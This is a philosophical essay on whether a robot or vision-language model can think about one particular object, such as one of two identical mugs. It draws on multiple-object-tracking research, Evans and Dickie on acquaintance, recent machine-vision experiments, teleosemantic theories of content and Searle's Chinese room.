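Later work has also cast doubt on a fixed limit of four or five. People can follow as many as eight slow-moving objects, but only one if it moves fast enough. Holcombe and Chen kept the objects well apart to stop them interfering with each other, and found that people could track one object at much higher speeds than two. At high speeds, people who tried to track two did no better than if they could track only one. If four indexes were available at every speed, adding a second object shouldn't have made such a difference. Holcombe and Chen conclude that objects compete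 for a limited resource, and that each half of the brain has its own supply.

*Tracking Multiple Objects Is Limited Only by Object Spacing* offers a different explanation, based on two experiments in which large changes in speed and tracking time did not affect performance as long as the spacing stayed the same. This is hard to reconcile with Holcombe and Chen's finding that speed matters even when objects are far apart. Holcombe (2023), in *Attending to Moving Objects*, concludes that the number of objects people can track varies with the display, and that they can keep more positions up to date than colours or shapes. Ayare and Srivastava (2024), in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*, try to explain tracking without Pylyshyn's indexes.

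The exact number of objects that can be tracked matters less to whether they are available for thought than how tracking works. Pylyshyn thought that indexes work before attention does. If tracking instead depends on attention, then attention may be what connects a thinker to a particular object.

### Acquaintance through attention

Imogen Dickie defends a view of this kind in *We are acquainted with ordinary things* (2010). She defines acquaintance as being able to think about a thing because of a perceptual link with it, without using a concept or description to identify it. This definition drops Russell's demand for certainty, but Dickie still has to answer the old arguments that only inner items such as sense-data can be objects of acquaintance.

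One of these arguments assumes that experience gives us only patches of colour and shape, so we have to describe a mug as whatever lies behind them. *We are Acquainted with Ordinary Things* cites three kinds of evidence against this assumption. When people attend to part of an object, their attention automatically spreads to the rest of it. They see a partly hidden object as continuing behind whatever hides it. They can also track several objects at once, as in Pylyshyn's experiments. These findings suggest that vision organises the scene into whole, lasting objects before the perceiver describes anything. If so, attention can connect the perceiver to the mug itself.

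The other argument is that perception can mislead us. In *4. 'This'*, from a summary of the later book *Fixing Reference*, Dickie considers someone who looks at a grapefruit and thinks "that is orange". On Dickie's account, a group of beliefs is about an object if the way the thinker justifies them makes them match that object unless something unlucky happens. Dickie adds the empirical claim that "that" beliefs formed through attention do reliably match the object attended to, if it is an ordinary material thing. This reliability is enough to make the belief about the grapefruit, even though the thinker could be wrong or could doubt that the grapefruit exists.

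Dickie says that the mind needs to think about things outside itself, and that this need guides it when it forms beliefs by attending to an object. Unusually, the argument treats this need as the source of the beliefs' justification. But having a goal that makes an activity sensible is different from having grounds for a belief. Dickie recognises that the argument seems to slide from one to the other, but thinks the gap can be closed.

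In *Singular Representation*, Openshaw (2018) finds serious problems in both Evans's and Dickie's accounts but keeps an idea they share. To have a singular thought about a cat, a thinker needs a mental representation that "locks on" to the cat and gives the thinker a reliable way to form true beliefs about it. On this view, thinking about a particular thing is partly an epistemic achievement.

### Swapping the robot's mugs

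Together, these accounts give a list of conditions that one can apply to the robot with two white mugs, though none of them applies the conditions to such a robot. In one test, someone slides the mugs past each other in view of the cameras. In another, someone covers the cameras, swaps the mugs and uncovers the cameras.

| Condition | Proposed by | Mugs cross in view | Mugs change places under cover |
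|---|---|---|---|
| Information comes from the mug | Evans | Met | Fails under the cover, then met by the mug now on the left |
| The system uses this information directly in beliefs about the mug | Evans | Met if its records are beliefs | The same, once the cover is off |
| The system can find the mug | Evans | Met | Fails under the cover, then met for the mug now on the left |
| The system keeps track of the mug | Evans | Met if the labels stay with their mugs | Fails |
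| The system can recombine its concepts freely | Evans | Depends on its reasoning, not on the swap | The same |
| Its hold on the mug doesn't rest on a stored description | Pylyshyn | Disputable | Fails, because only the stored position links old and new |
| Its beliefs reliably match the mug | Dickie | Met | Fails for old records kept under the label |

When the mugs cross in view, label 17 should stay with the mug that was originally on the left. This is hardest when one mug passes in front of the other, and real trackers sometimes swap labels then. People face the same problem. Pylyshyn reports that people can keep tracking objects that disappear gradually at an edge, as if moving behind a screen. They do much worse when the objects suddenly vanish and reappear, or shrink to a point and grow back.

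Whether the robot meets Pylyshyn's condition is disputable. Its tracker stores the mug's last position and looks for the nearest region in the next image, so one could say that it finds the mug by a description, "the thing nearest to where 17 was". But Pylyshyn asks whether the *cognitive* system uses stored properties to keep track of the object. In the robot, the positions stay inside the tracker, and the language module needs only the label. Pylyshyn also suggests a simpler mechanism that would treat two clusters as the same if most of their elements overlapped from one moment to the next. An engineer could replace the robot's tracker with this mechanism without changing how the robot behaves in most situations. It would be odd if the robot's ability to think about a mug depended on which mechanism the engineer chose.

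Evans's conditions leave the engineers less choice about what label 17 is about in the covered swap than they seemed to have. Suppose that the robot lifted the original left mug before the swap and recorded under label 17 that it was half full. While the cameras are covered, someone swaps that mug for the other one, which is empty. During this time the robot has no perceptual link to either mug, so it cannot have a demonstrative thought about one. When the cover comes off, its new information comes from the empty mug. If the robot has thoughts at all, "that mug is white" is now about the empty mug. The robot mistakes this mug for the one it lifted and so concludes that it is half full.

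On Dickie's account, the beliefs under label 17, taken as a group, may not be about any single mug, because some come from one mug and some from the other. The engineers could avoid this by changing the robot so that it opens a new label whenever its view is interrupted. Interpreting label 17 differently would not be enough.

Any temptation to say that the robot meant the original mug all along is weak evidence about what the robot can think about, and the same is true of the bees in a similar case that Grush describes. Scouts from a bee colony find a hollow log, and experimenters replace it with another like it before the colony moves in. It seems natural to say that the bees wanted the original log. Evans's story about the receptionist suggests that we say this because we know where the scouts' information came from and assume that the bees' aim concerned that log.

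Failing the covered swap doesn't show that the robot falls short of human thinkers, because a person who looked away while someone swapped two identical mugs would make the same mistake. People can make similar mistakes even while watching. *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* reports that people who successfully track a set of targets are poor at recalling which target is which. They know that an object is one of the targets but not, for example, whether it started in the corner. A tracker that kept labels 17 and 18 apart through many crossings could do better than people on this task.

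The location condition may be harder for other machines to meet. The example robot can reach for the mug and use any miss to correct its estimate of the mug's location, much like the person wearing prisms. But suppose a program receives pictures of the mugs from a camera in an unknown building and cannot find out where the camera is. The program is then in the television viewer's position, and by Evans's standard it could think of a mug only as the cause of certain images.

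### Who the thinker is

Several of the conditions are purely functional. Engineers can test whether a robot's information comes from a mug, whether its arm can find the mug and whether its label stays with the mug. At least in principle, they can also test whether the robot combines its concepts freely. Other conditions use words that apply only to minds. Evans's perceiver treats information as relevant to their *thoughts*, and Dickie's perceiver forms *beliefs* because the mind *needs* to think about things outside itself. It is less clear that a robot needs anything, even though its builders need it to keep track of mugs.

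Evans's conditions therefore explain which object a thinker has in mind, but not what makes something a thinker. A thermostat takes in and uses information from a room without relying on background beliefs, but nobody would say it treats this information as relevant to its thoughts about the room. A robot that meets the functional conditions has a good claim to have thoughts about *this* mug if it has thoughts about anything.

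Lerman's account also requires the perceiver to grasp that they are attending to the object. An engineer could program a robot to store "currently selected: 17" and make this record available to its other systems. A sceptic could reply that recording a fact about its own processing is not the same as grasping that fact.

Evans explained what makes the person the one who perceives, and his account requires only the right organisation. In a passage that Smithies discusses, Evans notes that evolution could link an animal's senses to its behaviour long before it produced a conscious subject. Such an animal uses information without consciously perceiving anything. Conscious perception arises when the same information also feeds "a thinking, concept-applying, and reasoning system", so that the subject's thoughts and plans depend on it. Evans says that the person, and not just some part of their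 brain, then has the information.

If this is right, a robot whose arm controller is the only component that uses label 17 is like the unconscious animal. A robot that also uses the information under the label to reason and plan may consciously perceive the mug, depending on whether its reasoning and concepts count as real. On Evans's account, the robot can't really reason about the mug on the basis of its camera images while perceiving it unconsciously. A sceptic who thinks it can has to reject his account of consciousness, even if they keep his other conditions.

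Smithies rejects Evans's account for several reasons. It gives a sufficient condition for perceptual information to be conscious, but not a necessary one. The obvious way to complete it is to add that information is conscious only if it feeds a system that uses concepts, but this would imply that chimpanzees are not conscious if they can't recombine concepts freely enough. Requiring only that the information feed some central system that controls action would be too weak, because insects combine what they perceive with stored information to find their way around, and a system like that could apparently be entirely unconscious.

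These objections are stronger against the completed versions than against Evans's original claim, which concerns only creatures that think and reason. Smithies has another objection that applies more directly to Evans's claim. We ordinarily suppose that consciously seeing a mug helps to explain how we can think about it. Evans's account reverses this explanation, because it counts the information as conscious in virtue of our using it to think about the mug. A functionalist might accept the reversal and say that the organisation of the system explains both.

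Smithies agrees with Evans that demonstrative thought and conscious perception go together, but suggests a different reason, which is that demonstrative thought may by its nature depend on conscious perception. Campbell also holds that it does, and explains our knowledge of which object we are thinking about by our conscious attention to it. If this view is right, a robot could pass every functional test on the list and still be unable to think "that mug".

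## What current machine vision does with individual objects

Whether current machines pass the functional tests is an empirical question. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have addressed it, mostly by testing whether systems group the parts of an image into separate objects and whether they keep track of one object among others that look the same. A system that does both has a functional link to particular objects. None of these experiments tests whether the system has subjective experience, so passing or failing them is not evidence about that.

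### From pixels to patches

Many current systems process images with a vision transformer, a neural network that handles an image in small pieces. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) studied such networks in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*

1. Software brings the image to 518 by 518 pixels and cuts it into 1,369 small squares, called patches.
2. It converts the pixels of each patch into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and adds information about where the patch sits in the image.
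3. A layer of the network compares each patch's vector with all the others and mixes in information from the ones that match best. Engineers call this operation attention, though it need not resemble human attention.
4. Further layers repeat the operation, 24 times in all in the larger networks.

By the end of processing, the vector for a patch on a mug's handle also carries information about the rest of the picture. But no step in that processing separates the mug from the table, so if the network represents the mug as one thing, it must do so through relations between patches.

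### Whether the patches add up to objects

Li and colleagues looked for such relations with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read one fact from a network's vectors while the network stays unchanged. Given the vectors of two patches, their probe classified the patches as belonging to the same object or to different ones. On DINOv2-Large, a network that learns from images without labels, the probe was right 90.2% of the time. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. On MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches, the probe reached only 76.3%. The grouping therefore depends on how a network learns, not on its design alone.

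A network could do well on this test by recognising kinds of things, such as mug and table. Li and colleagues therefore made an image containing two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The early layers grouped things by surface appearance. The middle layers separated the identical cars, but the later layers grouped all the red cars together. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to keep lookalikes apart and then discards that information. If the robot's network treats its two white mugs in the same way, the rest of the robot may receive a representation that separates the mugs or one that lumps them together, depending on which layer it reads.

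The grouping information also seems to help with outlining individual objects. When Li and colleagues shuffled it between patches, the score on this task fell from 35.1% to 28.2%.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, argues that the probe's high accuracy is misleading. Two random patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. On a standard collection of photographs, the probability that the probe linked two patches of one object fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. It then levelled off, and the signal that remained at long distances seemed to reflect the object's class.

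Singal also found that the probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. A simple similarity comparison of the patches' vectors showed only about half that gap. So the network carries some information about which patches go together, but this information mixes nearness with kind, and it is least dependable for telling apart objects of the same kind, like the two mugs.

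### Indexes in vision-language models

A vision-language model joins a vision network to a language model so that it can answer questions about images. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, examined how one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B, finds the object it has to describe. They gave it pictures of coloured shapes with a caption that described all the shapes but one, and the model had to describe the remaining shape. Its middle layers encoded that shape's location, and only later layers encoded its colour and form. This order suggests that the model first computes a code for the location, which Assouel and colleagues call a position ID, and then uses it to look up the features there.

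Assouel and colleagues then altered these codes to see whether the answers would change. In one experiment, the picture contained four different shapes, and the model had to complete a sentence giving the colour of one of them. The researchers swapped the position IDs of two shapes inside the model without changing the picture. The model then gave the other shape's colour, and the swap was 93% to 99% effective, depending on the pair of positions.

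Assouel and colleagues compare position IDs with the visual indexes that Pylyshyn proposed for people. Both lead to an object's features without describing them. But a visual index follows an object as it moves, whereas a position ID in a still picture is tied to a location. If the mugs changed sides between two pictures, the ID for the left side would lead to a different mug.

Position IDs also become weaker when objects resemble each other. With sixteen shapes in view, the model was right 79% of the time when the shapes were fairly distinct and 59% when they shared more colours and forms. Assouel and colleagues replaced the weak position IDs with averages from the more distinct pictures, which raised the score from 59% to 70%. Weak position IDs therefore explain about half of the loss.

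Other work points to similar codes. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found codes for location attached to a model's internal representations of object words, and similar codes for time in models that process video. Altering the location codes changed where the model placed the objects. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces information about the order of objects mainly to the vision network, with a second source in the language model. Amplifying this information corrected errors on ordinary photographs, which suggests that the codes matter outside artificial displays.

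### Keeping one label on one thing

A still picture cannot show whether a system keeps track of an object over time. In a video tracker such as SAM 2, a user marks a mug in one frame and the network outlines it. The program stores this outline and features of the region inside it. For each new frame, it compares the image with what it has stored, outlines the region that matches best and stores the result. It links these outlines into one series by giving them all the mug's label.

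A robot that moves around also needs a way to keep track of the mug when it turns away and the mug leaves its view. Some robots keep a scene graph, a map in which each object has an entry connected to places and to other objects. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Kimera, which builds its graph from camera images and motion sensors. A robot with this kind of system estimates its own movement and adds what its cameras detect to the map. When it turns back and finds a mug where it had recorded one, it updates the existing entry instead of creating a new one.

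The robot keeps the mug's entry through an interruption that would make a simple tracker lose the mug, but only because the mug's place and kind still match the record. The robot would therefore fail the covered swap, as it does with label 17.

### The shell game

In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and then swaps the cups. No single frame shows where the ball is, so the viewer has to follow the cup that hides it. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, made 50 videos with cups and 50 with face-down cards, each with three objects and five swaps. Every model they tested in March 2026 scored about 33%, the same as guessing.

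Earlier tests had hidden this weakness. Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on an older set of videos, but some of those showed cups that were transparent or looked different from one another. On the 65 videos with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%. A model that finds a cup again by its appearance is linked to whichever cup looks that way, so it cannot reliably pick out the original cup when all the cups look the same.

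Liu and Lee also proved that the two tasks differ in difficulty. A system can find a distinctive object in the last frame by searching all parts of the image at once, but to follow five or more identical objects, it has to combine the swaps in order. If a widely held conjecture about computation is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for videos of every length unless it produces intermediate steps.

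By November, some systems could play the game. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared existing models with their own, RecurrentVLM, on the cup videos and on longer games.

| System | Five swaps | Sixteen swaps | Where it keeps the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, answering at once | 30% | 32% | In one pass through its layers |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning first | 96% | 34% | In written text |
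| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning first | 84% | 78% | In written text |
| An agent that uses SAM 2 | 100% | 83% | In a separate tracker |
| RecurrentVLM | 100% | 91% | In an internal state |

The models that reason before answering write down where the ball is after each swap. They track the cup with a description, such as "the cup now in the middle", which they revise as the cups move. Pylyshyn's indexes were supposed to make such descriptions unnecessary. The results are therefore good evidence that these models can follow an individual object through a short game, but weaker evidence that they do it the way Pylyshyn thought people do.

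In an ordinary transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Ye and colleagues used probes to find where a model of this type represented the ball's position. The representation moved one attention layer deeper about every two swaps, so no layers were left after about ten swaps. RecurrentVLM instead feeds each attention layer's output for earlier frames back into the same layer when later frames arrive, so it can keep updating the position. After training on games of at most 30 swaps, with one image per swap, it was right on 99% of games with 50 swaps.

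Ye and colleagues also copied the internal state from one game into another halfway through. In 98% of cases, the later answers followed the ball from the first game. The state has much the same role as the robot's label 17, because the answers depend on it and it changes as the cups move. The design has a drawback on general questions about videos, where RecurrentVLM was 7.7 points worse than an ordinary model on the order of events, though it was better at giving the state of things after an action.

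### Counting, and finding the one someone means

Counting also requires a system to separate individuals, since it has to include each item exactly once. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 problems that required them to count items, trace paths or compare parts of an image. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models have replaced all six since July, and the test had only five problems of each type. Still, GPT-5.5 failed all five problems that asked for the number of connected shapes, although people found them easy. A model can evidently name what is in a picture well without being able to go through the items one by one.

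In conversation, a system may also have to work out which thing another person means. Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, using recorded games in which one person described one of three coloured patches and another had to pick it out. They gave multimodal language models the picture and the conversation. The best model, a large version of Qwen2-VL, chose correctly 87.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for people. When each item was a grid of nine colours, the model was correct 66.5% of the time and people 92.7%.

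Some errors came from confusing a position within a grid with the grid's position in the row. If a speaker mentioned a purple square at the bottom right, models tended to choose the grid on the right. The human listeners also had an advantage, because they could ask the speaker questions while the models only read the conversation. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

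Even a perfect score here would show only that a model can find whatever fits a description, not that it understands "that one" when someone points to or looks at a mug. A closer test would show the model two identical mugs that only the speaker's gesture or gaze tells apart. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gives one reason to expect models to struggle with such a test. It shows a person whose head faces the camera while the eyes turn to the left. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, answered on all three tries that the person was looking towards the observer. This one illustrative case doesn't show how common the mistake is.

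### What a wrong answer reveals

A single right answer doesn't show that a model is reliable. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* announces a test of whether models can answer simple questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time. Its 544 questions use text and images. Google says leading models had made significant progress on the test over the previous six months.

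One public question is about the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. To answer it, a model has to pick out particular letters and attach the right colour to each. Doing this consistently matters on Dickie's account, which requires beliefs to match their object *reliably*.

It is often hard to tell why a model answered wrongly. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest involved inferring something that the picture did not show. But such sorting relies heavily on what the models write, and Sminchisescu (2026), in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, warns against treating a verbal answer as the whole of a system's perceptual state. In one example from *HumanSightBench*, a model gave the right answer but pointed to the wrong part of the image as evidence.

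Liu and Lee found a clear case of the opposite mismatch. In some of their videos, nobody swapped the cups. When Gemini-3-Pro was asked where the ball was at the end, it often identified the right cup but then described a series of swaps that never happened, which led it to a wrong answer. It was nearly always right when asked where the ball was at the start. Its link to the cup was good enough, and the error came from what it did afterwards. The weak position IDs that Assouel and colleagues repaired were a different problem, because the link itself had deteriorated.

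### Supplied images and live cameras

Nearly all of these experiments give the system pictures or recordings that someone else chose. Sminchisescu distinguishes systems that only use the observations they are given from systems that also decide what to observe, for example by choosing a viewpoint or moving an object. This difference affects what a system could find out about a particular mug.

When a user uploads a photograph of the two mugs to a chatbot, there is a causal path from the mugs to the chatbot's answer. But the mugs may have broken since, and the chatbot cannot look at them again or work out where they are from the picture alone, so it fails Evans's location condition. It can crop and enlarge the picture, but this adds no new information from the mugs. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, a model with a tool for cropping video scored only 26% on the short cup games.

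A system connected to a fixed live camera keeps receiving information from the mugs, so it can track them and correct its records, but it can't see behind a box that hides one of them. The example robot can move its cameras to look behind the box. A system doesn't need to move its camera to track objects, since RecurrentVLM tracks cups in recordings, but moving the camera lets it check what a recording leaves uncertain.

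Some recent systems connect what they sense to what they do. Sminchisescu cites Gemini Robotics, a robot-control system that reasons about images and space to plan a task, estimate its progress and move. Such systems may keep updating their estimate of the scene and change their plans while they act.

If a robot uses information from a mug to guide its hand to the mug, a successful grasp is evidence of the kind of link that Evans's location condition requires. It is weaker evidence that the robot can keep track of that particular mug over time, because if the task is to fetch any mug, a robot that takes the nearest one will do as well as one that keeps track of each.

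A successful grasp also doesn't show that the robot used the words of its instruction to pick out the object. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested robot control programs with instructions that conflicted with the layout of the scene. One program completed the instructed task on 97% of trials when only the instruction identified the task, but on none when the layout identified a different task. A second program followed the conflicting instruction on 28% of those trials. A robot with this fault might pick up the left mug every time someone says "that mug", because the left mug was the correct one in training.

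## Whether the right causal connection and function are enough

A robot that guides its gripper to a mug has a working connection with that mug. The drinks machine that accepts American quarters also has a working connection with coins, but its states are correct or mistaken only because of its owners' purposes. The argument that a robot's states could be correct or mistaken independently of its owners' purposes starts with animals. A state in a frog's brain responds to passing insects and makes the frog snap at them. If the frog snaps at a pellet instead, it makes a mistake, whether or not anyone interprets it that way. Suppose the state is about insects because of its causal connection with them and its biological function. Then a machine that acquired the same sort of connection and function would also have states that are about things in their own right.

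Accounts of this kind are tracking theories. On the crudest version, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* shows why this fails, using the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. On this version, the person's state represents cats or crumpled paper, so the person was right. A tracking theory has to exclude the paper from what the state represents, and the best-known theories do so by appealing to functions.

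Most of them take a thing's function to be whatever past things of its type did that explains why the type survived. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped animals survive and reproduce. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise didn't help, so making it isn't their function. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform, as a damaged heart does, so an account based on function can allow for mistakes.

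### Dretske: the function of carrying information

Fred Dretske started from a relation called indication. A state R indicates a condition C if, in the right background conditions, C is certain to hold whenever R occurs:

P(C | R) = 1

In a neighbourhood where doorbells ring only when visitors press them, a ring indicates that someone is at the door. Dretske imagined that people start making doorbells out of nuts, so that squirrels press them too and a ring no longer indicates a visitor. Indication can never be mistaken, because if no one is at the door, the ring didn't indicate that someone was.

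To allow for mistakes, Dretske proposed that R represents C if some process recruited R to cause a movement because R indicated C. To apply this to an example that isn't Dretske's, suppose that a robot practises on tables with and without mugs. Learning strengthens an internal state that occurs only when there is a mug and connects this state to reaching. The state now has the function of indicating mugs. Later, someone props up a life-size photograph of a mug and the robot reaches for it. The state doesn't indicate a mug this time, but that is still its function, so it misrepresents the photograph as a mug.

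The definition of indication requires that the state *never* occur without a mug while the robot is learning. Jerry Fodor doubted that real learning often meets this standard. Dretske gave several arguments against relaxing it.

Tracking theories also have trouble with states that are always wrong. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (2012), Mendelovici considers the possibility that nothing is really coloured, so that our colour experiences misrepresent objects in the same way every time. If nothing was ever coloured, no process could have recruited these experiences to indicate colours.

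### Millikan: what the user of a state needs

Ruth Millikan's theory doesn't require perfect reliability, because it bases a state's meaning on what uses the state rather than on what produces it. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. Running into the trees helps a monkey survive when a leopard is near, so the first call means that there is a leopard. A monkey that gives this call when there is no leopard gives a false alarm, even if false alarms are common.

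On Millikan's account, a state represents the condition that had to hold on past occasions for using the state to help its user. The system that produces the state and the one that uses it can be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system produces a state that its prey-catching system uses when it snaps, and snapping fed the frog only when there was food in front of it. Millikan concludes that the state means "frog food there".

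The robot's arm controller uses the state. If training kept the controller's settings because they led the gripper to mugs, the state means that there is a mug at a certain place. The state is therefore false when the photograph causes it, even though it sometimes occurred without a mug during training.

Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about the kimu, colour-blind creatures that acquire a mutation making them respond to red. They enjoy the sight of it, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and is the only reason the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in a kimu means something like "no snorf this way". But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the result and replies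 that what a state represents need not be what causes it. For example, a tortoise can recognise food even though nutritional value is invisible.

The same problem could arise for a robot that learns from rewards. If the training program gives a reward whenever a sensor in the gripper registers 300 grams, the presence of something that weighs 300 grams explains the robot's success. On Millikan's theory, the robot's state may then be about that rather than about mugs. What the state represents would depend on a detail of the scoring that never affects the robot's cameras.

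### Which link in the chain

Light travels from the mug to the cameras and produces voltages in their sensors. The voltages produce activity in an early layer of the network, which leads to the later state that guides the arm. The state therefore varies with every link in the chain, not just with the mug. The distance problem is how to decide which link the state is about. It matters because each choice implies different mistakes.

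| If the state is about | It is mistaken when |
|---|---|
| The mug | A convincing photograph sends similar light into the cameras |
| The light | A faulty sensor produces the voltages without the light |
| The sensor voltages | A software fault activates the early layer without the voltages |
| Activity in the early layer | A later part of the network misfires |

Dretske illustrated the problem with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, which takes them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their deaths. Their upward movement is then a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and the bacteria's history fits both descriptions.

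Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If the robot could also learn to detect mugs by touch, sound or weight, no fixed list of signals would match what the state indicates. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, and the list is then complete. Dretske could reply that the creature might have learned further ways, but Loewer was unsure whether this reply would work. The requirement also seems to rule out representation in senses that work from birth.

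Millikan has a more direct answer. Reflected light doesn't feed a frog, and closing a gripper on light doesn't lift anything. But a frog catches a fly only if light from the fly reaches the frog's eyes, so the conditions for success seem to include the light as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a solution has to exclude the links in the causal chain that are too near, as well as include the one at the right distance.

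Karen Neander's proposal was designed to solve the distance problem. The visual system responds to light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way around. Similarly, if training changed the robot's early layer because the changes helped the robot respond to mugs, then the later state represents the mug, not the early layer. This seems to be the best answer to the problem, because which response is the means and which is the end is a fact about how the system developed.

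On Neander's theory, a visual system can be selected only for responding to features that affect it, so the frog's state means "something small, dark and moving", not "food". By the same reasoning, the robot's state would mean "something white, curved and with a handle". If the robot saw a wax model of a mug that collapsed in the gripper, its state would be false on Millikan's theory but true on Neander's.

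Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), offers another way to select the distant object. Burge argues that representing objects begins with perceptual constancies, which are capacities to perceive a property as the same while the stimulation changes. As someone walks towards a mug, its image on the retina grows, but the mug doesn't seem to get bigger. The growing image can't explain why the mug's perceived size stays the same, so the explanation has to mention the mug. Burge thinks that bees have such capacities. The magnetic bacteria would not count as having them, because they only follow the local field.

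The robot would have something like a constancy if it recorded the mug as nine centimetres tall from every distance, and as white under both a bright lamp and a dim one. The patterns of light that lead to the record "nine centimetres" have little in common except that something nine centimetres tall could have produced each of them. This counts against a critic who says the record is about the list of patterns. A harder case for Burge is the automatic white balance in a phone, which keeps paper looking white in photographs under different lamps. Few people would say the phone perceives the paper. Burge could answer that the phone is not an individual that uses the result to guide what it does, but the robot does use its record in this way.

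Burge doesn't think biological function explains representation, because a perception can help an animal without being accurate. An animal that runs from every shadow may survive by being wrong most of the time. Millikan can agree that this animal is usually wrong, since running helped its ancestors only when the shadow belonged to a predator. They disagree about whether survival explains the standard of accuracy or only coincides with it.

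So far, these theories explain how a state can represent a kind of thing at the right distance, but not how it can be about one mug rather than its twin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a state's content from its target. When someone takes crumpled paper for a cat, the content is "cat" and the target is that piece of paper. Tracking theories mainly explain content, so they can explain why a record means "white mug", but the record's target may depend on the information link and the tracking that connect label 17 to the left mug.

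Functions may still help settle whether a label is wrong after the covered swap, in which someone exchanges the mugs while the cameras can't see them. If the tracker learned from videos and training penalised it for moving a label from one object to another, its labels have the function of staying with individual objects, and label 17 is wrong after the swap. If training rewarded the tracker only for marking whatever stands on the left, there is no error. On a tracking theory, whether the label is wrong depends on how the tracker was trained, whatever the engineers later say about its labels.

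### Searle's answer to the robot reply

The best-known objection to this approach began as an argument about language. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for answering Chinese messages with other Chinese symbols. People outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but the person inside does not. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

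According to the robot reply, the symbols in the Chinese room mean nothing because they have no connection with the world, but a computer that controlled a robot with a camera and limbs would have this connection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* presents the reply as an appeal to causal relations between symbols and the things they apply to, which makes it an early argument similar to the tracking theories' case for machines.

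Searle answered by putting the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of the symbols the person hands out move the robot's arms and legs. The person doesn't know this and follows the rules as before. *The Robot Reply* (Lee, 2002) quotes Searle's conclusion that "the robot has no intentional states at all".

The main rejoinder is that the person inside is only one part of the robot. On a tracking theory, what a symbol represents depends on its causes, use and history, and no component has to know about these, just as the cells in a visual system don't know where their signals come from. Margaret Boden similarly argued that Searle confuses the brain, which makes understanding possible, with the person who understands.

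This shows that the ignorance of the person inside is weak evidence about the robot. It doesn't show that the robot's states are about anything, and Searle could say that brains have causal powers computers lack. Stevan Harnad replies in his Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that nobody yet knows what these powers are or how to find them. He accepts that computation alone is not enough, but thinks the robot reply "contained the seeds of an answer". A robot does more than compute, since turning light into voltages is a physical process, not symbol manipulation.

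Searle's argument also began with understanding Chinese, which is a demanding standard for a robot that sorts mugs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* raises the possibility of a sophisticated robot that has the beliefs and desires of a dog but understands no language. Even if Searle is right about Chinese, showing that such a robot has no beliefs about objects such as a bowl requires a further argument.

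### Five kinds of grounding

Harnad turned Searle's objection into the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese can look up each symbol, but will find only more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same problem for neural networks, which compute with vectors instead of symbols, and call it the vector grounding problem. They think that researchers have confused five things that "grounding" can mean:

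- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it stands for, as "mug" is connected to mugs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to sensory or motor representations, such as the look of a mug or the movement of lifting one.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "mug" to "cup" and "handle".
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing.
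- Epistemic grounding connects words to stored information, such as a database entry about mugs.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor, but connecting the word "mug" to an internal image of a mug doesn't explain what makes the image about mugs. Adding more words or a database raises the same question, and speakers can agree on a meaning only if their thoughts already have one. The main exception is logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other words.

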